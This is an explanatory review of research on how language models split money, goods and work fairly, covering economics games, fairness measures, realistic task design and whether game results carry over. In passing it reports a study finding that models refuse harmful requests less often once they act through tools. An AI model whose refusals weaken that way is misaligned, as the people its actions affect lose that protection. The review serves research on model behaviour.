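# Fair division by language models in realistic tasks

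## What does it mean for a language model to divide something fairly?

Fair division is the problem of sharing money, goods or work among people who each have some claim on them. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed many rules for it, and economists have run laboratory experiments on how people do it. Anyone who asks a large language model to split a budget or draw up a work schedule gives it a small fair division problem.

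Those cases can look very different. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it has $100 and must decide how much to give another player. The model replies with a number, often 50, and the task ends. In another case, a manager uploads a list of six employees, their review notes and the size of the bonus pot, and asks the model to complete the bonus sheet and file it. The model reads the notes, fills in six cells and files the sheet. The manager didn't ask what would be fair, and the model gets none of the money, but six people's pay depends on its entries.

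The researcher's request is a labelled game, meaning a standard economics experiment with the roles and payoffs spelled out. The bonus sheet contains an embedded decision, which is a choice about who gets how much that arises inside another task and that an observer infers from what the model does. Models often share generously in labelled games. Whether they do anything similar on the bonus sheet has to be tested, and part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as similar. An even split is generous when the model could have kept the money, but it may be unfair when six people worked unequal hours for it.

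### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would keep everything, so economists interpret any gift as a sign of generosity, a sense of fairness or concern for the other person.

The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, adds a veto. A proposer offers part of the sum to a responder, who can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. In theory, the responder should therefore accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer the smallest amount possible.

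People do neither. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that the average gift is about 28% of the money. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) use that meta-analysis as their human benchmark in *Benevolent Dictators?*. For the ultimatum game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer 40% on average and responders reject 16% of offers. A later meta-analysis, *Social preferences across different populations*, applies the same selection rules to both games. It estimates an average gift of 30.6% from 144 dictator results and an average offer of 42.58% from 96 ultimatum results.

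People offer about twelve points more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game. Fairness alone would produce the same offer in both, so part of an ultimatum offer is meant to avoid refusal. The gap also depends on where the players live. The same meta-analysis predicts dictator gifts of about 36% in the least economically developed countries in the sample and 21% in the most developed, while ultimatum offers fall only from 42% to 38%. The human average is therefore a rough benchmark, especially for the dictator game.

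There is another problem with holding models to this standard. To keep the two games comparable, the researchers included only experiments that used at least $4 in real money and neutral names for the players. They reasoned that a dictator may decide differently when the earnings are hypothetical. A language model's earnings are always hypothetical, so none of the dictator games that models have played on paper would have qualified for the human database. A model that "gives away" 46% has done something rather different from a student who leaves the laboratory with less cash.

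### How models play them

Most early studies found that models split things more evenly than people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates fifteen comparisons of models with humans, many of them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the bargaining games, the models usually made more equal offers than people did. Teo worked largely from abstracts and could seldom tell how big the difference was.

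Einwiller and colleagues' experiment found the same direction, but also a good deal of instability. They ran the dictator game on eight models, among them GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, using ten neutral wordings and repeating each ten times. They varied one thing at a time: the amount, the unit (dollars, bitcoin, litres of water, kilograms of rice) or the system prompt, which is the standing text an operator places before the user's message. The typical answer was almost always an even split. When models departed from it, they mostly gave away more than half, though the small Qwen 2.5 model tended to keep more.

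Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect. The long prompt that DeepSeek wrote for its own chatbot made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, markedly more generous. Grok's prompt had a similar effect, and Claude's had no significant effect. Gemini was the least consistent model. It gave away far more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum rose, whereas people become less generous. One weakness of the design is that each model also converted its own free-text answers into the numbers that the researchers analysed.

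A single word can affect a model's choices more than a page of general instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, ran the dictator game on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave away 46.4% on average with no persona, 49.1% with a generous persona and 22.1% with a selfish one. The team found internal features that differ between the two personas, and strengthening or weakening these features moved giving towards half or towards nothing. The same adjustment changed choices in the ultimatum game and in games of trust and common contribution. This is decent evidence of something shared across games, although every social setting they tested was a textbook game.

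Newer models differ too much for "models share generously" to describe them all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50% of the total, and OpenAI's newest offered less. In games where each player can either cooperate or exploit the other, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. The larger models played each game only once against each opponent, so their individual scores are rough.

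*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) makes the strictest comparison with people. Under a criterion fixed in advance, a model matched people only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human average lay within five percentage points of zero. Of twelve open-weight models, only Qwen2.5-14B met this criterion for ultimatum offers, offering exactly the human average of 40%. Seven others offered about half, three offered about a fifth, and one offered 60%. In the dictator game, no model matched the human average of 28%.

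Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were weighing payoffs or repeating the results of a famous experiment. He showed each model, as responder, a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In the ordinary version, refusing earned nothing. In an altered version, refusing earned 40 points, so a responder maximizing its points would refuse any lower offer. Only R1-Distill, a small model with reasoning training, did this reliably. Qwen3-32B began refusing offers up to 30, roughly the threshold for human responders in the ordinary game, but it accepted 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40. An average offer or rejection rate would hide these differences.

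These twelve models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and Bin Tareaf says that results from them establish nothing about the most capable systems. The human results he compares them with come mostly from Western university students. Still, the altered-payoff test exposes a risk with any labelled game, which is that a model may know the usual answer because the game is in textbooks.

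### Owner, allocator, delegate, adviser

In both games the model owns a share, so it loses whatever it gives away, at least on paper. In most real work, the model has no share of its own.

The model that files the bonus sheet is an outside allocator, meaning that it divides among others and receives nothing. It gives up nothing by splitting the bonus evenly, so an even split is no evidence of generosity. The split may reflect a rule, such as giving equal pay more weight than differences in output, or it may mean that the model ignored the review notes. A model's role can also change how it divides. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on division problems from an earlier study of people, casting the model sometimes as an outside planner and sometimes as a recipient. All four models chose differently as recipients, but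 the change of role made no statistically detectable difference to people's choices.

A delegate acts for one side of a deal. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the other side is the counterparty. Suppose a model negotiates with a supplier for a small firm, and a deal would leave the two firms $100 better off in total than no deal. If the model proposes an even split, it offers the supplier $50, some of which its principal might have kept. This could be a sound tactic, since the supplier might refuse a stingy offer, or it could be generosity at the principal's expense. We can't tell which from the offer alone. A model may also offer a different split when it acts for a user than when it acts for itself.

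The principal's wishes are not obvious either. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how appropriate different splits are when a human decides and when a model decides on a person's behalf. In the dictator game, they rated an even split highest in both cases. They rated keeping everything, which earns the principal the most, somewhat lower when a model decided than when a human did. But the game did not involve a job, and a firm that pays for a purchasing agent may well feel differently.

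A person can accept, change or reject an adviser's recommendation, whereas a delegate acts without approval at each step. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with access to an adviser, a delegate and a coach that gave feedback on their own ideas. When an adviser suggests 50:50, that is evidence of what the model recommends, but the final split also depends on the person it advises. Whoever follows the advice bears any loss from it. An adviser may also have good reason to recommend an even split because it is easy to defend to the other side, which has little to do with what the model would choose if it made the division itself.

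### Yardsticks

Even with the role settled, "fair" has several exact meanings, and they can conflict when there are only three items to divide. Ana and Ben have to divide a laptop, a desk and a lamp. Ana values them at 60, 30 and 10, and Ben values them at 50, 10 and 40. The values add up, so each of them values all three items together at 100.

There are n people. Person i values their own share at uᵢ, person j's share at vᵢ(Aⱼ), and everything together at Vᵢ. The table compares two ways of dividing the objects.

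| Yardstick | Condition or formula | Ana: laptop. Ben: desk and lamp. Values 60 and 50 | Ana: laptop and desk. Ben: lamp. Values 90 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | everyone gets the same amount | impossible with three objects | impossible with three objects |
| Equitable | uᵢ = uⱼ for every pair | no, a gap of 10 | no, a gap of 50 |
| Envy-free | uᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair | yes | no, Ben envies Ana |
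| Proportional | uᵢ ≥ Vᵢ / n for everyone | yes, both reach 50 | no, Ben gets 40 |
| Maximin | the smallest uᵢ is as large as possible | yes, 50 | no, 40 |
| Greatest total | Σuᵢ is as large as possible | no, 110 | yes, 130 |
| Gini coefficient | ΣᵢΣⱼ\|uᵢ − uⱼ\| / (2n Σuᵢ) | 0.045 | 0.19 |
| Jain index | (Σuᵢ)² / (n Σuᵢ²) | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Envy depends on each person's own valuations. If Ana takes only the laptop, Ben has no reason to swap, because he values the laptop at 50 and his desk and lamp together at 50. Ana has no reason to swap either, since she values his two objects at 40 and her laptop at 60. If the desk moves to Ana, she gains 30 and Ben loses 10. The total value rises by 20, so the second split is the efficient one, meaning that it has the highest total value regardless of who receives it. But Ben now envies Ana, because he values his lamp at 40 and her two objects at 60.

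Exact equitability can be wasteful. Apart from handing out nothing, the only way to make Ana's and Ben's values exactly equal is to give Ana the lamp, give Ben the desk and throw the laptop away, which leaves each with 10. Economists therefore usually also test whether a split is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. This split fails that test badly. Because exact equality is often impossible, Hosseini and Khanna use a looser definition, under which a split is equitable if it has the smallest gap available.

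Allowing payments would remove most of the conflict. If the values are in dollars, Ana can keep the laptop and desk and pay Ben $25. Both then end with $65, the total stays at $130, and neither would want to trade places. An allocator has to favour one yardstick over another when the goods can't be split and no payment is possible.

Envy-freeness and maximin can also favor different splits, though they agree for Ana and Ben. In an example from Hosseini and Khanna, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and the other values them at 35, 40 and 25. The maximin split gives the first person the first good and the second person the other two, which the second person values at 65. The first person values that pair at 55, so they envy the second. No way of handing out all three goods avoids envy here. Envy disappears if the first person gets the first good, the second person gets the second,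 and nobody gets the third. But they then value their shares at 45 and 40, less than half of the total of 100, so the split is not proportional.

Researchers need to state which fairness criterion they are scoring, and to try more than one, because the criterion a model applies is not fixed. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), a model's criterion depended on what the question asked it to decide rather than on the allocation. The exception was envy-freeness, which models appealed to whenever an allocation satisfied it, however the question was framed.

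The last two rows of the table are simpler measures of how uneven a list of numbers is. For 60 and 50, the differences, counted in both directions, sum to 20, and 2n times the total is 440, so the Gini coefficient is 20/440, or 0.045. For 90 and 40, it is 100/520, or 0.19. Zero means perfect equality, and the maximum for two people is 0.5. The Jain index ranges from 1/n when one person has everything to 1 when all shares are equal. It is 12,100/12,200, or 0.99, for the first split and 16,900/19,400, or 0.87, for the second. Small gaps barely change it because it uses squares.

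Both indices would also give a perfect score to the split that throws the laptop away, and both depend entirely on which numbers are used. If we count objects instead of values, the two splits in the table are equally uneven, since each leaves one person with two things and the other with one. The choice of numbers is harder to avoid in an office. Suppose two employees share a 400 dollar bonus for a job on which one worked 30 hours and the other 10. If a model pays them 200 dollars each, the Gini coefficient is 0 for pay and 0.25 for pay per hour. If it pays them 300 and 100 dollars, in proportion to hours (a different idea from "proportional" in the table), the coefficient is 0.25 for pay and 0 for pay per hour.

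## How is a fairness decision built into a realistic task?

Building a fairness decision into a realistic task takes more work than writing a dictator game, which needs only two sentences. The task has to lead the model to make the choice without an explicit request. Researchers have built such tasks around computing budgets, work rosters and shared food orders, using much the same method each time.

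### From a shortage to a score

The task needs a shortage. If three employees would each be content with $3,000 and the pot holds $12,000, a model can satisfy them all, and we learn nothing about its priorities from how it divides the money. In one scenario that Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built for *Worse Together*, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens, the units of text AI companies bill by, and the shared budget was 100 million. A shortage can also be less obvious. In the work roster that Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) use in *EconEvals*, every worker gets a task, but only some tasks are large, and pay depends on task size.

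The model also needs an ordinary job, described the way someone at work might describe it. In the token scenario, one person writes that her forty tests are evidence for Monday's launch review, and another says Friday would be fine for hers. Neither mentions fairness, so the model has to infer from their reasons whose work matters more. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) casts the model as the mayor of a small town who assigns paid tasks to residents. The chosen resident earns a commission whether or not they solve the task, so a mayor who always picks the most capable resident concentrates the town's income.

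The split should follow from things the model would do anyway in that job, such as cancelling a run, editing a shared cart, assigning a worker or filing a form. The mayor, for example, only names one person for each task, and the distribution of income results from many such choices. This design keeps the decision close to real work, but a split can also arise by accident, because the model skipped a step or happened to start with one person's request.

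Before running anything, the researcher fixes reference points, usually the greatest total that the resource could produce and the most even split available. Without them, a pay gap of $500 is hard to interpret, since it could be the smallest gap possible or one that the model could easily have closed. For a small problem, a program can find both points by trying every combination. The researcher can then place the model's result on a line between them. If E is the most even outcome, T the outcome with the greatest total and x the outcome that the model brought about, its position is

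λ = (x − E)·(T − E) / |T − E|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists of differences entry by entry and adding the results, and |T − E|² is the second list dotted with itself. A position of 0 is the most even outcome and 1 is the most productive. Fish and colleagues score their roster this way, using revenue and the gap between the highest and lowest worker pay.

The score comes from the log of what the model did, because the model's own summary of its work may be wrong. A program can read amounts from the log, but other information takes interpretation. Paliskara and colleagues scored every outcome mechanically, but they used a Claude model to judge whether one agent had agreed to let another cancel its job. They did not check its judgments against human ones.

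### One bonus pot in three versions

In a hypothetical example, a language model working as a manager's assistant must file bonuses for three people from a pot of $12,000. Carla worked 40 hours and produced 50% of the output, Dan worked 40 hours and produced 30%, and Elif worked 20 hours and produced 20%.

| Rule | Carla | Dan | Elif | Pay per hour (Carla, Dan, Elif) | Gini coefficient of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
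| Equal split | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $100, $100, $200 | 0 |
| By hours | $4,800 | $4,800 | $2,400 | $120, $120, $120 | 0.13 |
| By output | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $150, $90, $120 | 0.20 |

Carla does best if output counts, Dan if hours count, and Elif if everyone gets the same. A well-known theory of pay by the psychologist Adams can support either of the unequal splits. Adams held that a distribution is equitable when the ratio of rewards to contributions is the same for everyone (a different sense of "equitable" from the one in the table of yardsticks). Hours are a contribution, and output is arguably a better measure of one. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) builds a fairness measure on Adams's idea.

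The assistant pays out $12,000 whichever rule it follows, so the example has no greatest total, and the three rules have to serve as reference points. The formula above doesn't work on a scale from "equal" to "by output", because the by-hours split would score 0.57 and look like a compromise between the two, even though it follows a different rule exactly. Elif gets $2,400 under both unequal rules, so only Carla's and Dan's entries show whether the assistant divided the money by hours or by output.

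A researcher could present this choice as a labelled game. The dictator game in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) opens with "Hi, let's play a game" and then has the model divide $100 between itself and another player. The bonus version could open the same way, list the hours and output of players A, B and C, and ask the model to divide $12,000 among them while keeping nothing for itself. If the model gives each player $4,000, it has chosen equality after being given all the relevant facts. But the researcher can't tell whether it would have looked for those facts unprompted, or whether it would enter the same amounts on a payroll form. The model may also be repeating what it has read about such games.

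A short story can replace the game. It describes a manager who has asked her assistant to fill in the bonus sheet, gives the same figures, and ends with the question of what the assistant enters. The model can now draw on the workplace setting and what it has learned about managers and bonuses. But it is still only describing an action, and its answer could be its own recommendation or a guess at what an assistant in such a story would do. Even an answer that sounds sincere is weak evidence of behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote, using 4,941 scenarios. The two consistently failed to match, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

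In the tool-using version, the manager writes, "Please file the team's bonuses before payroll closes at five." The model has a folder with a timesheet and an output report, and a tool that submits the bonuses. It has to find the figures in the files itself. The log records which files the model opened, what it entered and whether it asked the manager anything before filing.

The log helps the researcher interpret an entry of $4,000 each, since a model that opened both records may have put equality first, while one that opened neither probably just divided by three. A sheet that divides the money by output is harder to interpret, because the model may apply that rule wherever it can or may be guessing what this manager wants. The filed sheet therefore shows what the model does when given the job, which the game and the story can't show, but it leaves more doubt about why. The researcher should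 also count runs in which the model stops to ask the manager which rule to use, because asking is a choice too.

There is some evidence that models decide differently when they can act through tools, but it comes from refusals of harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on harmful requests, first in plain conversation and then in versions that added one element of tool use at a time. All eight refused less often once they could act through tools. Telling a model that it was an agent made no consistent difference. Under the ordinary agent instructions, showing it the tools accounted for between 35% and 88% of the total drop, depending on the model. Dividing a bonus is not a harmful request, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But adding one element at a time would suit the bonus example, because it could show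 at which step a model's split changes.

### What each control rules out

A single filed sheet could have several ordinary explanations, so researchers add extra runs to rule them out. The table shows the usual extra runs for the bonus task.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Competence check | Tells the model to pay strictly by output, then strictly by hours, then equally | The model couldn't find the records or do the sums |
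| Game label restored | Presents the same people, records and amounts as an economics game | The game and the job gave different results only because their facts differed |
| Swapped roles and names | Gives Carla's record to Elif and Elif's to Carla, and reorders the rows | The model favours a name or the top row |
| Reworded instructions | Sends the same request as a paragraph, a list and a form | The result depends on one phrasing |
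| Repeated runs | Has the model file the sheet 30 times | The result was a fluke |
| Single-agent baseline | If each employee has their own agent, also has one assistant act for all three | The agents failed to coordinate, whatever split each would have chosen |

The competence check is needed to interpret a filed sheet. If a model can produce $6,000, $3,600 and $2,400 when told to pay by output, but files $4,000 each without that instruction, lack of skill does not explain the equal split. However, the instruction also tells the model to find the output report, which it might otherwise never open. The log of opened files is therefore needed as well, to show whether the model opened the report.

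Restoring the game label shows whether the setting changes the decision. Robinson and Burden (2025) tested this in *Framing the Game* with the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both exploit. They had a model write 100 stories for each combination of topic, world and relationship, and showed every story twice with the answer labels A and B swapped. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated in 72% of stories about allies and 44% of those about enemies. Its choices varied just as much when it had noticed that the story was a prisoner's dilemma.

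However, these stories described the results in words, such as a gain in reputation or a feeling of frustration, instead of giving the payoff table. Some may have made exploitation look more tempting than others, so part of the variation may come from different stakes instead of different settings. A labelled version of the same facts would remove this doubt.

A model may still recognize a game after its label is removed. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models playing disguised versions of tic-tac-toe and other games often identified the original game from the rules alone.

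Rewording the task is the most important control, because nobody can predict which models are sensitive to wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told models to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, and wrote this description as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table. Changing only the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points over 30 runs per condition, but moved another model's rate by one point. Changing names can have less effect. Fish and colleagues tried 36 names for the user in a question about taking money now or later and found no significant difference.

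Repeated runs help only if the researcher looks at more than the average. Suppose the assistant files the sheet ten times, splitting equally in five runs and by output in the other five. The average is $5,000, $3,800 and $3,200, a split it never filed. Fish and colleagues therefore report how much each model's score varies between runs. Repetition doesn't help when a model always gives its most likely answer, because every run comes out the same. *Fair Like Us?* ran all its open-weight models this way and measured uncertainty by varying the division problems instead of repeating them. For the bonus sheet, a researcher could do the same by using teams with different hours and output.

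### What the model knows and who can answer back

The researcher decides what the task is before applying the controls, and some of those decisions affect the result as much as any control.

One choice is whether the instructions mention fairness. Fish and colleagues tell the model that it has two conflicting goals, revenue and equal pay, and give no weights. This tests how much weight the model gives equality, but not whether it would think of equality on its own. The manager's message in the bonus example tests the latter. Some instructions only hint at fairness. Paliskara and colleagues, for example, end their request to a single agent serving several people with "Do your best for everyone." It seems best to run the task both with and without a mention of fairness. If a model pays by output when the manager asks for the bonuses, and equally when she asks for fair bonuses, it has an idea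 of fairness that it doesn't apply unprompted.

The task designer also chooses which facts about need and merit the model can see. *Fair Like Us?* drew each person's value for each object at random, so its division problems include neither need nor merit, and its results are about preferences only. The bonus example shows merit, in the form of hours and output, but not need. If a note in the folder explained that Elif cut her hours to care for a sick parent, paying everyone $4,000 would be a plausible response to her situation and would no longer look like an oversight. Whether the model can see other people's shares also matters. In *Fair Like Us?*, hiding or revealing them changed how often models called their own share fair, sometimes in the opposite direction from people.

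In that experiment the model judged a share of its own, so it had a stake. It almost never swapped shares with someone else when the swap would help them but leave it worse off, although people sometimes did. The pattern of judgements stayed much the same whether the sharers were pirates, siblings, competitors or refugees. That seems at odds with what Robinson and Burden found about allies and enemies, but their stories involved deciding how to treat the other party, which can reasonably depend on whether that party is an ally.

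The assistant that files the bonus sheet has no stake in how the money is divided. A researcher could give it an indirect one by adding a rule that unspent money returns to the manager's budget. The assistant would then be dividing the money between the manager it works for and the staff, as well as among the staff, and it could underpay all three employees.

Finally, the recipients may or may not be able to object, which changes what an even split means, as it does in the dictator and ultimatum games. If the staff can appeal, the assistant might file $4,000 each to avoid complaints. This would not prevent every complaint, because Carla and Dan would both get more if the money were split by hours. Recipients who can object may also respond to things other than the amounts.

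### Tone and reasons

Organizational psychologists use the term interactional fairness for how people communicate a decision, including whether they are respectful and give adequate reasons. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether it affects which offers models accept. One GPT-4 agent proposed how to share ten tokens with a second, which could accept or reject the proposal. Binkyte instructed the proposer to be respectful or dismissive, to give a clear or vague reason, and to offer five, four or three tokens. The setting was either a shared project or a competition. She ran each of the 24 conditions five times. The table gives the number of acceptances out of five.

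| Proposal | Equal split, shared project | Equal split, competition | 6:4 split, shared project | 6:4 split, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful, clear reason | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Respectful, vague reason | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, clear reason | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissive, vague reason | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The responder rejected every 7:3 split. It accepted all 20 equal splits that were proposed respectfully, but only 13 of the 20 that were not. It accepted a 6:4 split only in the shared project, and only when the proposer was both polite and clear. The amount therefore mattered most, but the wording could still change whether the responder accepted an equal or slightly unequal split.

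Binkyte concludes that respect matters more in collaboration and reasons more in competition, but the counts for equal splits don't support that. In the competition, a dismissive tone halved the proposer's acceptances, compared with a drop of a fifth in the shared project, and vague reasons didn't reduce acceptances of respectful offers. With five runs per condition, though, neither reading is secure.

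The design also did much to encourage the effect. In the competition, Binkyte told the responder to assess the clarity of the justification and the respectfulness of the tone, so it was partly following instructions. The proposer also wrote its own messages, so tone and content did not always vary separately. In one case it offered an equal split and explained that its own tasks were "the most complex and critical". The responder rated the explanation four out of five but rejected the offer as demeaning. That may be why a clear reason did worse than a vague one when a dismissive proposer offered equal shares in the shared project. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may weigh tone differently.

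Even so, the experiment shows that any task that records only amounts can miss how a model treats people. Suppose the bonus sheet has a comments column and staff, or agents acting for them, can appeal. Two models could both pay by output, but Dan might appeal only against the one that wrote "low performer" beside his $3,600, and not the one that explained the rule. Researchers who want to compare only the splits have to keep the wording of the comments the same, while those who want to know how the models treat people have to save and score the comments too.

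## Do choices in labelled games predict choices elsewhere?

A model's result in a labelled game could predict its behaviour on the bonus sheet in two ways. The average could carry over, so a model that gives away 40% in the game would also give away about 40% on the sheet. Or the ranking could carry over, so the most generous model in the game would also be the most generous on the sheet, even if every model gives less there.

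A labelled game can rank models correctly by generosity without predicting how much they concede elsewhere, and it can predict the average concession while getting the ranking wrong. Suppose three models give away $50, $40 and $30 out of $100 in a dictator game, then concede $10, $8 and $6 more than they need to out of every $100 when negotiating for a firm. The game greatly overstates their generosity but puts them in the right order. If they conceded $30, $40 and $50 instead, the game would predict the average exactly but reverse the order. A firm choosing between models needs only the order, while a firm estimating how much its purchasing agent will concede needs the amounts.

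Researchers usually measure the second kind of carry-over with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise together exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the variation and one of 0.7 to about half.

### People in games and outside them

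Economists have had the same doubt about people. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises six reasons, given by Steven Levitt and John List in 2007, why choices in laboratory games might not match choices outside. Experimenters watch the participants, who can rarely be sure of staying anonymous. The setting influences choices in ways experimenters can't fully control. The stakes and the people differ from those in ordinary life. Games also allow only a few options and a short time horizon.

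Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez brought 363 people to a London laboratory three times in one week. On the second day, participants played seven one-off games, including dictator and ultimatum games, for real money. On the third day, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five favours: to carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. One of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and behaviour outside was statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two.

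The test could have missed weak links, because each favour involved only 44 to 73 people. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. The published version of the study, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), added a review of earlier research, in which the average correlation between behaviour in games and behaviour outside them was only 0.14.

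People who gave more in one game tended to give more in others, so the games measured something consistent, but it hardly predicted favours outside them. The same could be true of the internal features that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, which linked one textbook game to another. The gap is not limited to students. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking studied the Tsimane, who live by foraging and small-scale farming in lowland Bolivia. Giving in the games had no robust correlation with how much food people shared, how much communal work they did or what they contributed to a feast.

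Average giving can also differ between labelled games and real settings. Winking and Mizer (2013), in *Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving*, staged a dictator game at a bus stop in Las Vegas without telling anyone that it was an experiment. A man hurrying to the airport offered the person waiting there $20 in casino chips while a second stranger stood nearby on the phone. Nobody gave the second stranger anything, even in a version where the man mentioned that the two could split the chips. In laboratory versions, almost two thirds of people give something. The comparison is not quite fair, because a person who receives chips at a bus stop may not realize there is a decision to make, but that is also true of many real opportunities to share.

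Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, found much better agreement when they made the game resemble the situation they wanted to predict. Their participants, mostly students in Barcelona, played different versions of the dictator game with about €5. A few days later, after an unrelated session that paid €15 in cash, they crossed a square where an assistant was collecting for charity. The table shows how well each version predicted what they gave in the square. Each correlation is based on about 100 people.

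| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Standard game with another participant | €1.38 | 0.21 |
| The recipient is a charity | €2.24 | about 0.18 |
| The recipient is a charity, and participants first earn the money | €1.34 | about 0.58 |
| As above, and an assistant asks for the donation in person | €1.21 | 0.65 |

The first and last versions had similar average gifts, but the last was much better at predicting who would donate. Most of the improvement came from making participants earn the money. The last version almost copies the scene in the square, so its success in predicting behaviour there is not very surprising. The added details did not help predict who would later look up volunteering opportunities.

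This suggests that a game should predict a model's behaviour on a job better when it shares the job's main features. One of the most important may be whether somebody earned the money. The standard dictator game leaves this out, but the bonus sheet is largely about it.

### Six games as realistic stories

Most research on models has varied how a game is presented rather than testing the same model on a real job. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on realistic stories built from six games in which two players each choose between two options at the same time.

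The team started from a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 risks in which several parties' decisions affect one another, matched each one to the games that could describe it, and wrote a story for every match. It then graded its 1,816 stories and passed 1,535. As a check, two members of the team read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and named the same game for 26. GPT-5.1 was also one of the 15 models tested, so it answered stories it had written.

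In one story, a defence minister must either accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. The minister does best by speeding up while the rival holds back, and worst in the reverse case. Both sides would rather hold back together than race. The story is a prisoner's dilemma, although the term never appears in it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

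Each model answered separately for each side. The main score is the share of scenarios in which a model's two answers together produced the highest total payoff. The table gives the average score across models for each game. The last column shows how that average changed when the team gave the models only the payoffs, without the story. This test covered 14 of the models.

| Game | Scenarios | The difficulty | Highest total reached, with the story | Change with payoffs alone |
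|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | Exploiting the other side always pays, but both lose if both do it | 47% | −47 points |
| Chicken | 379 | Aggression pays if the other side gives way and is disastrous if it doesn't | 77% | +2 points |
| Stag hunt | 317 | The best option is safe only if the other side chooses it too | 57% | −11 points |
| Coordination | 180 | The two sides need to match, and any match will do | 80% | +18 points |
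| Battle of the sexes | 141 | The two sides need to match, but each prefers a different match | 47% | −23 points |
| No conflict | 28 | One option is best for everyone | 100% | −7 points |

With the stories, models reached the best total in 61% of all scenarios. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rate ranged from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Chance variation between runs does not explain these differences. When the team gave 13 of the models 278 scenarios five times each, on average 92% of a model's answers to a scenario matched its most common answer.

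The ranking of models changed from game to game. Gemini 3 Flash scored 18% in the prisoner's dilemma but tied for the highest score in the stag hunt, at 85%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8% in the prisoner's dilemma and 87% in chicken. Such differences can be consistent because the games reward different choices. A player who expects the other side to cooperate gains by cooperating in a stag hunt but by defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. A score from one game can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when the stories come from the same source and follow the same format.

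### Adding the numbers and removing the story

The stories describe the outcomes in words, such as "by far my worst case". Cobben and colleagues also ran a version that added numerical payoffs to the story. They then looked at two scores for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, because in those games the best total differs from the Nash equilibrium that game theory predicts. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides exploit each other at the equilibrium, while in chicken one side gives way and the other doesn't.

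Across the 14 models that played both versions, adding the numbers raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and cut the share of answer pairs with the best total by 10.6 points. The two changes differ in size because some pairs are neither an equilibrium nor the best total, as when only one side cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma.

The average describes few of the models well. The share of best totals fell by 15 to 30 percentage points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. A story with numbers would have made the first group look more selfish than the same story in words.

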